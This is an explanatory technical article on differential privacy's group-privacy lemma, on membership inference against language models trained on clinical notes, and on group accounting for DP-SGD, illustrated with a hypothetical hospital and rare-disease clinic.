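# Group privacy in differential privacy and the detection of small groups in trained language models

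## Differential privacy, membership inference and what counts as a group

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record in a dataset can change what an algorithm produces from it. Computer scientists introduced it in 2006 for statistical queries on databases, and researchers later applied it to training neural networks. It protects most directly against membership inference, an attack in which someone examines a trained model and tries to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. Both ideas start from single records, but data about people often comes in groups, such as one patient's visits or one small clinic's files. An attacker might be able to detect that a group was in the training data even without being able to detect any single record in it.

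A hypothetical hospital fine-tunes a language model, meaning it trains an existing model further on its own clinical notes. A clinic that treats a single rare disease contributes either all twelve of its notes or none, so the training set has either 100,000 notes or 99,988.

### What the definition guarantees

Training involves chance. The order of the notes varies from run to run, and so does any noise that the trainer adds on purpose, so the same notes can produce many different models. Write M for the training algorithm, D for the dataset and M(D) for the model that comes out, which is a random quantity. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one protected unit, here one note that is present in one dataset and absent from the other. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use this form of the definition: M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential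 privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The set S stands for anything an observer might check about the model, such as whether it completes a certain sentence with a certain drug name. Because the inequality must hold for every S, nobody needs to guess what the observer will look for. It must also hold with D and D′ exchanged, so a note's presence cannot raise or lower the chance of an outcome by much.

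Epsilon (ε) limits how much one note can change the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0.1, one note can raise that probability by at most about a tenth. At ε = 2 it can multiply the probability by up to 7.4, and at ε = 8 by up to nearly 3,000, a limit that rules out very little on its own.

Abadi and colleagues describe delta (δ) as the probability with which the plain epsilon guarantee may fail, and they want it to be smaller than one divided by the number of records. In the hospital example, a δ of 1/100,000 is too large because, even with ε = 0, it would allow an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen note in full. That algorithm would completely expose some patient every time it ran.

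In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) describe the guarantee as a data holder's promise that a person "will not be affected, adversely or otherwise" by letting an analysis use their data. The promise holds whatever else the observer knows. Abadi and colleagues even allow for an attacker who controls every other training record.

### One step of DP-SGD

The definition does not prescribe an algorithm, and many algorithms can meet it. The usual choice for neural networks is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent takes a batch of records, computes a gradient for the batch (the direction in weight space that changes the model's error fastest) and moves the weights a little way against it. In the version that Abadi and colleagues set out, one step goes like this:

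1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N records enters with probability L/N, where L is the expected batch size.
2. Compute each record's gradient g separately and clip it, by dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient shorter than the threshold C stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C.
3. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Divide by L and move the weights against the result, scaled by the learning rate.

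Clipping lets the trainer choose how much noise to add. With C = 1, an unusual note whose raw gradient has length 50 can shift the sum by at most 1, the same limit as for a routine note, so noise of a known size can mask either one. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, stresses that each record's gradient is clipped individually, before averaging. Many ordinary training runs also clip gradients, for stability, but Abadi and colleagues point out that clipping after averaging is usually enough for that purpose, and this does not limit each record's contribution separately.

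Each training step causes some privacy loss, and a run takes thousands of steps, so the trainer needs a way to add up the losses. Abadi and colleagues give an example with batches of 1 percent of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps. The best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34 for this run, and their accounting method gave ε ≈ 1.26. Both values describe the same training, and only the proof improved. So epsilon is a proven upper bound on leakage, and the true leakage may be well below it.

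### Membership inference as a test with two errors

Membership inference is older than language models. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (2008) that they could tell whether a pooled sample contained a given person's DNA, even when that person contributed less than 0.1 percent of it. Genetics researchers at the time published averages for their case groups, the participants who had the disease under study, because they assumed that averages protected participants' privacy. Anyone who had a person's genome could in principle use those averages to tell whether that person was in the case group and therefore had the disease. Dwork and Roth report that the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by closing public access to such data.

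In membership inference, an attacker tries to decide whether a model's training data contained a particular record. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) treat this as a statistical hypothesis test in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The attacker computes a score from the model's behaviour on the record and answers "member" if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. The attack's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is zero for random guessing.

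Differential privacy limits these rates directly. Let S be the set of models on which the attacker answers "member", and the definition becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

At ε = 2 with a negligible δ, no membership inference attack with a 1 percent false positive rate can identify more than 7.4 percent of members.

Many evaluations summarise an attack by its AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. Carlini and colleagues argue that this average hides whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. They imagine an attack that identifies 0.1 percent of people with certainty and guesses on the rest. Its AUC is barely above 0.5, even though it fully reveals the membership of the people it identifies. Conversely, a simple attack that flags the examples an image classifier fits best was right 60 percent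 of the time on a balanced set of members and non-members, but only 48 percent of the time on the 1 percent of examples where it was most confident of membership.

They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent. A low false-positive rate also matters when few of the people screened are in the data. If an attacker screens 10,000 people of whom 12 are in the data, a false-positive rate of 1 percent yields about 100 wrong accusations and at most 12 correct ones.

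The simple attack fails because some text is easy for any model to predict. A stock phrase like "patient denies chest pain" scores well under every medical model, whether or not that note was in the training set, while a garbled note full of rare abbreviations may score badly even after training. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes most uncalibrated attacks as good at detecting non-members but unable to tell an easy non-member from a hard member. To correct for this, the attacker uses a reference model, which is a comparable model trained without the record. Measuring how much better the target model predicts the note than the reference model does largely cancels out the note's own difficulty.

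Carlini and colleagues built a thorough version of this, with 256 comparison models, half of them trained on the record in question. On a small GPT-2 language model, it identified 1.4 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The simple attack identified 0.1 percent, the same as guessing.

A good reference model is hard to find. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, note that it must imitate the target closely while sharing little of its training data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much an ideal reference would help. They reran a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and swapped in documents chosen by coin flip from matched pairs. The Allen Institute's own run, with the same seed and otherwise identical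 data, served as the reference.

For documents that the model saw once, the attack reached an AUC of 0.767. At a 1 percent false positive rate, it identified 3.8 percent of members with one threshold for all subject areas and 16.5 percent with a separate threshold for each area. Attacks without any reference had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5, the value for random guessing. A single document therefore leaves a measurable trace on average, but in most cases the trace is too weak to act on.

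### Three questions about twelve notes

Banaei and colleagues distinguish between asking whether a particular document was in the training data and asking whether a collection was. In the clinic's case, a group is a set of k records that are all in the training data or all absent. The group size k is the number of records, not people, so k is 12 for the clinic's notes whether they describe twelve patients or one patient on twelve visits.

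Researchers have some choice in what counts as one record. *EL-MIA* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2025) sorts earlier attacks by the unit whose membership they test, from excerpts of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) to whole books and datasets. Its own attack tests an even smaller unit, a single name or phone number within a sentence.

For the hospital's model, the group question is whether the clinic's twelve notes were in the training data, and the individual question is whether one particular patient's note was. Since the notes were either all included or all left out, a certain answer to either question settles the other. But combining evidence from all twelve notes may reveal that they were included even when the evidence from each note is too weak to show it alone.

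The all-or-nothing rule also changes what a privacy guarantee has to cover. Because the clinic sends either all twelve notes or none, the guarantee has to compare a model trained on all twelve with a model trained on none of them. A guarantee for one record only compares training on twelve notes with training on eleven. Satvaty and colleagues mention an attacker who knows all but one member of a patient cohort and wants to identify the last. At the clinic, that attacker would not need the model, because if eleven of the notes were in the training data, the twelfth was too.

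Learning that a group of records was in the training data can reveal a diagnosis even if the model leaks none of their text. Suppose an insurer holds copies of twelve outpatient letters with the name of the disease blacked out. It knows from the hospital's published description of the training data that the rare-disease clinic was the only outpatient unit to contribute. If a test shows that the twelve letters were in the training data, the insurer learns what all twelve people have. It does not need a confident result for any letter tested alone. Dwork and Roth similarly note that a neighbour who knows you visited an urgent-care centre on a given day can narrow down your condition from that day's few diagnoses, without working out which record is yours.

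A third question is whether the model has learned a fact about people like these patients, which differential privacy deliberately does not prevent. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would rise whether or not she took part, so the harm comes from the finding rather than her participation. Likewise, the hospital's model might learn that a certain rash together with early hearing loss points to the rare disease. Someone could then use the model to infer that a person with both symptoms has the disease, even if that person never visited the hospital.

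With a group this small, however, it is harder to distinguish a general fact from a leak. A large study's finding survives the removal of one smoker, but the model may not learn the link between rash and hearing loss without the clinic's twelve notes. If the model reproduces that link, this is evidence that the notes were in the training data, provided that it could not have learned the link from anything else there, such as medical textbooks in the original training data.

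Strong privacy can stop a model from learning such rare facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) varied how often a fact appeared in the fine-tuning data. Models trained with differential privacy learned a fact only after several repetitions, and under stricter privacy budgets they failed to learn it even when it appeared much more often.

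### Models without an epsilon

The group-privacy lemma applies to a group like the clinic's. It turns a guarantee for one record into a weaker guarantee for any k records. But it requires an epsilon for the single-record guarantee, and most released language models have none. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in commercial AI services, notes that whoever trains the model has to build differential privacy in. The private fine-tuning methods it lists come close to the accuracy of non-private fine-tuning on several tasks, but none were evaluated in a production service.

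VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter Google model from 2025, is a rare example of a language model with a differential privacy guarantee. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, reported an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They called it the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The guarantee reduced the model's accuracy. VaultGemma scored 11 percent on a trivia test, compared with 40 percent for Gemma 3, a model of about the same size trained without differential privacy.

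If the hospital fine-tuned its model without differential privacy, it has no epsilon to put into the group privacy lemma. There is then no proven limit on how much the model trained on all 100,000 notes can differ from one trained on the 99,988 that did not come from the clinic. Even so, the clinic's 12 notes make up only 0.012 percent of the data and may have left no detectable trace.

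## The group-privacy lemma and the limit it sets on detection

Suppose the hospital did train its model with differential privacy, which guarantees each note's privacy with an epsilon and a delta. The clinic needs to know what guarantee covers its twelve notes together. The group-privacy lemma gives that guarantee for any differentially private algorithm. For a group of k records, epsilon is k times its single-record value, and delta grows exponentially with k.

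### Removing the notes one at a time

Let D₀ be the training set with all 100,000 notes. Remove one of the clinic's notes to get D₁, remove another to get D₂, and continue down to D₁₂, which contains none of them. Each dataset in this sequence is a neighbour of the next, so the single-note guarantee applies at every step. If δ = 0, then for any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(12ε) · Pr[M(D₁₂) ∈ S].

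Adding the notes back one at a time gives the same inequality with D₀ and D₁₂ exchanged. A guarantee of ε for one record therefore implies a guarantee of kε for any k records. At ε = 0.1, the clinic's notes together can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^1.2, or about 3.3.

The clinic would never send only seven of its notes, so the hospital would never train on D₅. The proof is still valid because it requires only that the guarantee would hold for such a dataset. The definition ensures this by covering every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those that nobody will assemble.

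In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced the definition, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) describe differential privacy as a Lipschitz condition. Such a condition caps how far a function's output can move for each unit that its input moves. The input moves one unit for each note, and epsilon is the cap. The lemma follows, just as a car that never exceeds 50 kilometres an hour can get at most 100 kilometres away in two hours.

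The distance between two datasets depends on how a guarantee defines neighbours. Some guarantees treat two datasets as neighbours if one has an extra record, and others if the two have the same size and differ in one record. Dwork and colleagues point out that a swap consists of one removal and one addition, so an add-or-remove guarantee of ε gives only 2ε for a swap. If the hospital would have replaced the clinic's twelve notes with twelve others to keep its total at 100,000, the two possible training sets are 24 add-or-remove steps apart, but only 12 swaps apart. Multiplying a published epsilon by k therefore gives the correct group guarantee only if k counts the kind of step that epsilon refers to.

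### How delta grows

A positive delta makes the arithmetic worse. Every step adds δ to the limit, and the factors from the steps before it multiply that δ. After two steps,

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

After k steps the slack is a geometric sum:

δₖ = δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

So an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record gives a (kε, δₖ) guarantee for k records. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, quotes a simpler version from Salil Vadhan, which replaces every term of the sum with the larger e^(kε) and so has slack k · e^(kε) · δ. Vadhan (2017), in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy*, notes that the same proof allows 1/(e^ε − 1) in place of the factor k, which comes very close to the exact sum for large groups. Vadhan had omitted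 the factor k in several applications of the lemma, and Victor Balcer spotted the error.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for one record, the numbers come out as follows.

| Group size k | Epsilon for the group | Slack, exact sum | Slack, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.0000011 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.000022 | 0.00004 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0014 | 0.0074 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.21 | 2.2 |

A guarantee with a slack of 1 or more rules nothing out, because no probability exceeds 1. At 100 records, the simpler version gives a slack of at least 1, while the exact sum is still below 1.

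With a larger epsilon, the guarantee breaks down at a much smaller group size. At ε = 1 and the same δ, the slack is 0.095 for the clinic's twelve notes and passes 1 at fifteen. To keep the slack for twelve notes at one in a million, the hospital would need a single-note delta of about 10⁻¹¹. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, put the breakdown at a group size on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε. Because of the logarithm, this size grows only slowly as delta shrinks. Lecture slides from OpenDP, a project that develops differential privacy software, recommend a delta as small as 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. At ε = 1, that moves the breakdown from about 14 records to about 35. The same slides more cautiously limit group privacy to groups of up to roughly 1/ε records. Beyond that size, e^(kε) is already large, even if the guarantee is not yet formally empty.

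A simple algorithm shows that the exponential growth can really happen and is not just an artefact of a crude proof. Suppose the hospital publishes a list of the diagnoses in its notes, and every note has exactly one diagnosis. For each diagnosis that occurs at all, the hospital counts the notes, adds random noise from a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential) with scale 1, and lists the diagnosis if the noisy count exceeds about 14.1. This algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. At this threshold, a diagnosis with only one note has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

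Only the clinic treats the rare disease. Each additional note it contributes multiplies the chance that the disease appears on the list by e, until that chance nears one half. With twelve notes the chance is 6 percent, below the lemma's limit of 9.5 percent, and with fifteen it would be 79 percent. The disease cannot appear without the clinic's notes, so anyone who sees it on the list can be certain that the clinic contributed. Bun and Steinke remark that a family of stability-based algorithms relies on this breakdown of group privacy to give more accurate answers.

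With δ = 0, such proof is impossible for a group of any size. If an outcome has probability 0 without the group, then Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · 0 = 0, so it cannot happen with the group either. The evidence can still become overwhelming as k grows.

### From the lemma to a limit on attacks

The limit on membership inference carries over from one record to a group. The true-positive rate is now the probability that the attacker answers "the clinic's notes were in" when the hospital trains on all 100,000 notes, and the false-positive rate is the probability of the same answer when it trains on the other 99,988. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, point out that these probabilities come only from the algorithm's own randomness. The two datasets stay fixed, and one can picture the hospital running its training program many times on each. The lemma then gives

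true-positive rate ≤ e^(kε) · false-positive rate + δₖ.

An attacker can also go wrong by missing a group that was there. Applying the lemma to the answer "the notes were not in", with the two datasets exchanged, gives a limit on misses:

1 − true-positive rate ≥ e^(−kε) · (1 − false-positive rate − δₖ).

Every attack must satisfy both inequalities. With ε = 0.1, a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, an attack can detect one note at most 1.1 percent of the time and the clinic's twelve notes at most 3.3 percent of the time. For fifty notes, the upper bound on the true-positive rate is 148 percent, so it imposes no limit, but the inequality for misses still requires the attack to miss the group at least 0.67 percent of the time.

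As with a single record, these limits hold whatever method the attacker uses, whether that is scoring each of the twelve notes and adding the scores, questioning the model about the rare disease, or inspecting its weights with unlimited computing power. A better way of pooling evidence can only bring the attacker closer to the limits.

The same limit has a simple form in terms of belief. Suppose that a coin flip decides whether the clinic's notes go into training, and that δ = 0. The odds start at 1 to 1, and seeing the model can raise them to at most e^(kε) to 1. The attacker's answer is therefore right with probability at most

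1 / (1 + e^(−kε)).

*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) states this formula for a single record. At ε = 0.1, it gives 52.5 percent for one note, which is hardly better than a coin flip. It gives 73.1 percent for ten notes and 99.3 percent for fifty.

Few real attackers start from even odds. An insurer who starts with a 1 percent estimate that the clinic contributed can end up at 3.2 percent at most if the group has twelve notes, and at 60 percent at most if it has fifty. So the 99.3 percent limit for fifty notes does not mean that an accusation against such a group would be 99.3 percent reliable.

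### Following the whole curve

The pair (kε, δₖ) is a summary of what the steps allow, and it discards some information. Dong and colleagues keep the full curve. For each false-positive rate a, let g(a) be the highest true-positive rate that the single-record guarantee allows. (They work with 1 − g(a), the lowest possible rate of misses, and call it a trade-off function.)

The walk now goes in the other direction, starting without the clinic's notes and adding them one at a time. Suppose the attacker answers "in" with probability a on models trained without the notes. After the hospital adds one note, that probability is at most g(a). The same bound applies when the hospital adds a second note, with g(a) as the false-positive rate, so the probability is then at most g(g(a)). After k notes, the limit is g applied k times to a. Dong and colleagues prove this for every trade-off function and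 show that no tighter limit holds in general.

For a pure guarantee with ε = 0.1, the function g multiplies a by e^0.1 as long as a is below about 0.475. Above that point the limit on misses is tighter, and g multiplies the distance from a to 1 by e^(−0.1). For ten notes and a starting false-positive rate of 0.303, five applications of g raise the probability to 0.5, and the other five raise it to 0.697. The best possible accuracy at even odds is therefore 69.7 percent for ten notes, slightly below the 73.1 percent given by the simple formula. For fifty notes it is 95.9 percent, compared with 99.3 percent from the simple formula.

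The gain is larger for a cautious attacker. With fifty notes and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the two inequalities together allow a true-positive rate of 99.3 percent, while the full curve allows 83 percent. The limits differ because the simple lemma applies the full factor of e^ε at every step, which is impossible once the attacker often answers "in".

As the group size k grows and ε shrinks with kε fixed, the curve approaches the one for distinguishing two Laplace distributions whose centres are kε apart. Dong and colleagues find that the two curves are already within 0.005 of each other for four records with kε = 1. No single pair of ε and δ describes the limiting curve, so they consider the usual definition too coarse for groups.

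### Gaussian noise

Many private algorithms, including DP-SGD, add Gaussian noise, which makes the group rule especially simple. Suppose the hospital publishes only the count of notes that mention the rare disease, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2 added. One note changes the count by at most 1, or half a standard deviation. The clinic's twelve notes change it by 12, or six standard deviations.

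Dong and colleagues build a privacy measure on this picture. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if detecting one record is at least as hard as deciding, from a single draw, whether a number came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. The hospital's count has μ = 0.5. For a group of k records, μ becomes kμ. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the limit on detection is

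true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + kμ).

At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, an attack on one note in this count can succeed 3.4 percent of the time, and an attack on ten notes 99.6 percent of the time. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 "basically non-private". At μ = 6, the value for the clinic's twelve notes together, an attacker can reduce both error rates to about one in a thousand. A guarantee that is reasonable for each note may therefore give the clinic as a whole almost no protection.

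Bun and Steinke use a related measure, concentrated differential privacy, which has a single parameter ρ. It concerns the privacy loss Z, the logarithm of how much likelier the published output is with the record than without it. Z is random because the output is random. The definition requires, for every α > 1,

E[e^((α−1)Z)] ≤ e^((α−1)αρ).

Roughly, this means that Z behaves no worse than a normal random variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so large losses are possible, but their probability falls very quickly as their size grows. If one record can shift a published number by up to Δ and the Gaussian noise added to it has standard deviation σ, then ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). A group of k records can shift the number by up to kΔ, so ρ becomes k²ρ. Bun and Steinke prove that k²ρ is an upper bound for every algorithm that satisfies the definition and that Gaussian noise attains it exactly.

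The rule for ρ has a factor of k² where the other rules have k. For Gaussian noise, ρ equals μ²/2, so multiplying ρ by k² describes the same loss of privacy as multiplying μ by k.

### When epsilon grows faster than k

Converting ρ back into an epsilon shows how both kinds of growth arise. Bun and Steinke show that ρ implies an epsilon of ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)) for any δ one chooses. For a group of k, substitute k²ρ:

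εₖ = k²ρ + 2k · √(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

The first term grows with the square of k and the second in proportion to k. For a small group the second term is much larger, so epsilon grows almost linearly. Suppose the hospital raises the noise on its count to a standard deviation of 10, so that ρ = 0.005, and fixes δ at 10⁻⁶. One note then has an epsilon of 0.53, and twelve notes have an epsilon of 7.0, about 13 times as much. Fifty notes have an epsilon of 38.8, compared with 26.5 under strict proportion. The two terms are equal at about 105 notes, and beyond that the quadratic term is larger.

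The terms are equal when epsilon is 8 · ln(1/δ), whatever the value of ρ. For δ = 10⁻⁶ that is about 110, which is far too large for the guarantee to be useful. While epsilon is small enough to be useful, it grows almost linearly with group size.

The practical advantage of ρ is that delta doesn't have to grow with the group. Starting from the single-note pair of epsilon 0.53 and delta 10⁻⁶, the general lemma gives twelve notes an epsilon of 6.4 but raises delta to 0.0008. Concentrated differential privacy gives them an epsilon of 7.0 and keeps delta at 10⁻⁶. At 26 notes the general lemma no longer guarantees anything, while the exact Gaussian curve still limits an attack with a 1 percent false-positive rate to a 61 percent true-positive rate. Ganesh explains why such gaps arise. The lemma uses only one epsilon-delta pair, so it works for any algorithm but is unlikely to be tight for a particular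 one such as DP-SGD, which has its own group accounting.

### Shared noise and separate noise

The factor k in kμ comes from the worst case, in which all k records shift the output in the same direction and a single draw of noise has to mask their combined effect. The published count is such a case, because the twelve notes add 12 to it while the standard deviation of the noise stays at 2.

Suppose instead that the hospital publishes a count for each of twelve symptoms and adds independent noise of standard deviation 2 to each count. Every note counts toward one symptom only, and each of the clinic's twelve notes concerns a different symptom. An attacker who knows what the counts would be without the clinic can subtract them from the published counts and add up the twelve differences. The clinic still contributes 12 to the sum, but the twelve draws of noise partly cancel, so the noise in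 the sum has a standard deviation of 2 · √12, or about 6.9. The clinic's contribution is therefore about 1.7 standard deviations, compared with six before. In general, independent evidence from k records adds up to √k · μ.

The gap between the two kinds of growth is wide even for small groups. The figures below are the highest possible true-positive rates when μ = 0.5 and the false-positive rate is 1 percent.

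| Group size k | All records shift one noisy number (kμ) | Each record shifts its own noisy number (√k · μ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 37% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 23% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 28% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

Ten records that all push the same way are as easy to detect as a hundred that each leave separate evidence.

In Bun and Steinke's measure, the parameters of separate releases add. The twelve counts therefore expose the clinic's notes to a total of 12ρ, compared with 144ρ for the single count. The total is also 12ρ if one patient's note enters twelve separate releases. This is why privacy loss can accumulate relatively slowly for one record over many training steps, but fast for many records in the same step.

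A language model lies somewhere between the single count and the twelve counts. It has many weights, and DP-SGD adds noise to every coordinate of the gradient. If the clipping threshold is 1, each of the clinic's notes pushes the weights a distance of at most 1 in one step. Twelve pushes of length 1 add up to a distance of 12 if they are in the same direction, but only √12, or about 3.5, if they are at right angles to one another. Notes written from one template probably push in similar directions, while notes about unrelated complaints should be closer to right angles. Pushes can also cancel, which makes the group harder to detect than some of its members.

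A guarantee for single notes contains no information about these directions. The lemma has to cover the case in which all twelve agree, so the hospital cannot promise the clinic the 28 percent in the table unless someone shows that the notes leave independent evidence.

### A useless ceiling is not evidence of a leak

The lemma gives only an upper limit on how much a model can reveal about a group. Suppose the hospital's model has an epsilon of 2 for each note. The lemma then gives an epsilon of 24 for the clinic, which allows the clinic's presence to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^24, or about 26 billion. A limit that high rules out practically nothing, but it does not show that the model reveals the clinic's presence.

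For example, a training program that ignores its data and always returns the same model leaks nothing about anyone. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0, and therefore also with ε = 2, because any program that meets a tighter limit also meets a looser one. Someone who knew only the ε = 2 limit would apply the lemma and get 24 for this program too.

Less extreme versions of the same problem occur in practice. Abadi and colleagues compared two epsilons for one run of DP-SGD, 9.34 and 1.26. For the clinic's twelve notes, these become 112 and 15, although the training is the same.

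At ε = 7, an attacker who starts from even odds on whether a single record was in the training data can be right up to 99.9 percent of the time. Lowy and colleagues call guarantees at that level "essentially vacuous". Yet in experiments, models trained with an ε of 8 or more have resisted the best available attacks. The researchers' explanation is that differential privacy guards against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset, and real attackers know far less.

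They therefore define a weaker guarantee, practical membership privacy, against an attacker who knows only a pool of records, half of which were randomly chosen for training. They apply it to the exponential mechanism, an algorithm that picks an option at random, favouring those with better scores. For certain pools, an epsilon of 7.5 under the usual definition corresponds to 0.1 under theirs. Such an attacker would be right at most 52.5 percent of the time, compared with a worst-case limit above 99.9 percent.

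That result explains how attacks can be weak even when the limit on detection is high, but it does not show that attacks on a group like the clinic's would be weak. The exponential mechanism is much simpler than the training of a language model, and the weaker guarantee covers only one record at a time. The guarantee also assumes that records were chosen from the pool at random, which leaves the attacker unsure about nearly all of them. The clinic's twelve notes are either all included or all left out, so an attacker who knows this only has to determine which.

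There is one inference from attacks to epsilon that the lemma does support. If an attack on a group beats the limit, the algorithm cannot have the epsilon that someone assigned to it. With a negligible δ, rearranging the inequality for true positives gives

ε ≥ (1/k) · ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

Suppose an attacker detects the clinic's twelve notes half the time, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The single-note epsilon must then be at least ln(50)/12, or about 0.33. An epsilon of 0.33 is still a strict guarantee for one note, because no attack on a single note with the same false-positive rate could succeed more than 1.4 percent of the time. An attacker can therefore detect the clinic's notes as a group even when no attacker could reliably detect any single note from its effect alone.

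## Group guarantees for language models trained with differential privacy

A trainer using DP-SGD can prove a tighter group guarantee than the generic group-privacy lemma gives. Each step uses a fresh random batch that rarely contains more than one of the clinic's twelve notes, so the noise in that step usually has to mask one note at most.

### Counting the group's records in each batch

With Poisson sampling, each record enters each batch independently with probability q, so the number of records in a batch from a group of size k follows a binomial distribution with k trials and success probability q. Ganesh bases an accounting method for groups on that number.

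Suppose the hospital trains with q = 0.01. A batch contains none of the clinic's notes with probability 88.6 percent, one note with probability 10.7 percent and two notes with probability 0.6 percent. Only about one batch in 5,000 contains three or more. Because clipping limits each gradient to length C, j notes can shift the batch's sum by at most jC. In units of C, the attacker's task at each step is at worst to distinguish pure noise, N(0, σ²), from the mixture

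0.886 · N(0, σ²) + 0.107 · N(1, σ²) + 0.006 · N(2, σ²) + …

where N(j, σ²) is a normal distribution centred on j. Ganesh proves that no arrangement of the gradients makes the group easier to detect than this. Software can then compute the distribution of the privacy loss for one step and convolve it with itself until it covers all the steps. The result gives the smallest delta for every epsilon. The calculation runs once for adding the group and once for removing it, and the worse answer counts.

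Ganesh tested the method on a benchmark with 2,000 steps, q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶. For a group of k records, the group's epsilon stayed close to k times the single-record epsilon even where it reached about 50, while the generic lemma gave an epsilon that grew exponentially. With a noise multiplier of σ = 1, the open-source library TensorFlow Privacy, which relied on the lemma, returned an infinite epsilon for groups of nine or more records.

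The infinity came from the limits of computer arithmetic. To guarantee a delta of 10⁻⁶ for nine records, the lemma requires a far smaller delta for one record. If the single-record epsilon is 3, that delta is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. But the same training run satisfies such a small delta only with a larger epsilon, which in turn requires an even smaller delta. This repeats until the delta is too small for the software to compute.

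If the attacker sees the model after every step, no general method can improve on Ganesh's result. In a one-parameter model where ordinary records have no effect and each group record has a gradient of −1 at every step, the change in the parameter follows exactly the mixture above. A real attacker usually sees only the finished model, which might leak less. Ganesh conjectures that, without special assumptions about the loss function, hiding the intermediate models makes little or no difference to the worst case.

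Tight accounting does not help a group whose true epsilon is large. At an epsilon of 50, the group has no meaningful protection, whether epsilon is calculated with the exact method or the lemma.

### Fixed batches and shuffled data

Ganesh also covers batches of fixed size, which are more common in practice than Poisson batches. When a group record enters a fixed-size batch, it replaces another record. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the sum shifts by 2C instead of C. For 50,000 records and batches of 500, a trainer therefore needs twice the noise multiplier to get nearly the same group epsilon as with Poisson batches.

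Many trainers shuffle the data and work through it in order, which gives an attacker more information than Poisson sampling does. Under Poisson sampling with q = 0.01, a note has a 37 percent chance of missing all of 100 consecutive batches, so the attacker cannot be sure that those steps used it. If the data is instead shuffled into 100 batches, the note enters exactly one, and an attacker who can rule out 99 needs to examine only the remaining one.

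In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) calculated the noise for random sampling but shuffled the data instead for efficiency. They consider this acceptable for comparing algorithms, but warn that shuffling can give worse privacy and that nobody should report guarantees for sensitive data on this basis. A hospital that shuffles its notes therefore cannot simply use Ganesh's figures for Poisson sampling.

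### The noise that a group guarantee costs

A trainer can also choose the guarantee for the whole group first, then calculate how much noise it requires. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) does this using Rényi divergence, which measures privacy loss through its exponential moments, much as concentrated differential privacy does.

The standard conversion from one record to a group is wasteful in this measure. It rounds the group size up to a power of two and triples the privacy cost for every doubling. A group of 33 records therefore counts as 64, and the cost rises by a factor of 3⁶, or 729. Jiang and colleagues instead average over the number of group records in a batch. For one step of DP-SGD, their limit is

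τ = 1/(α − 1) · ln( Σⱼ Pr[j] · e^(α(α−1)j²/(2σ²)) ),

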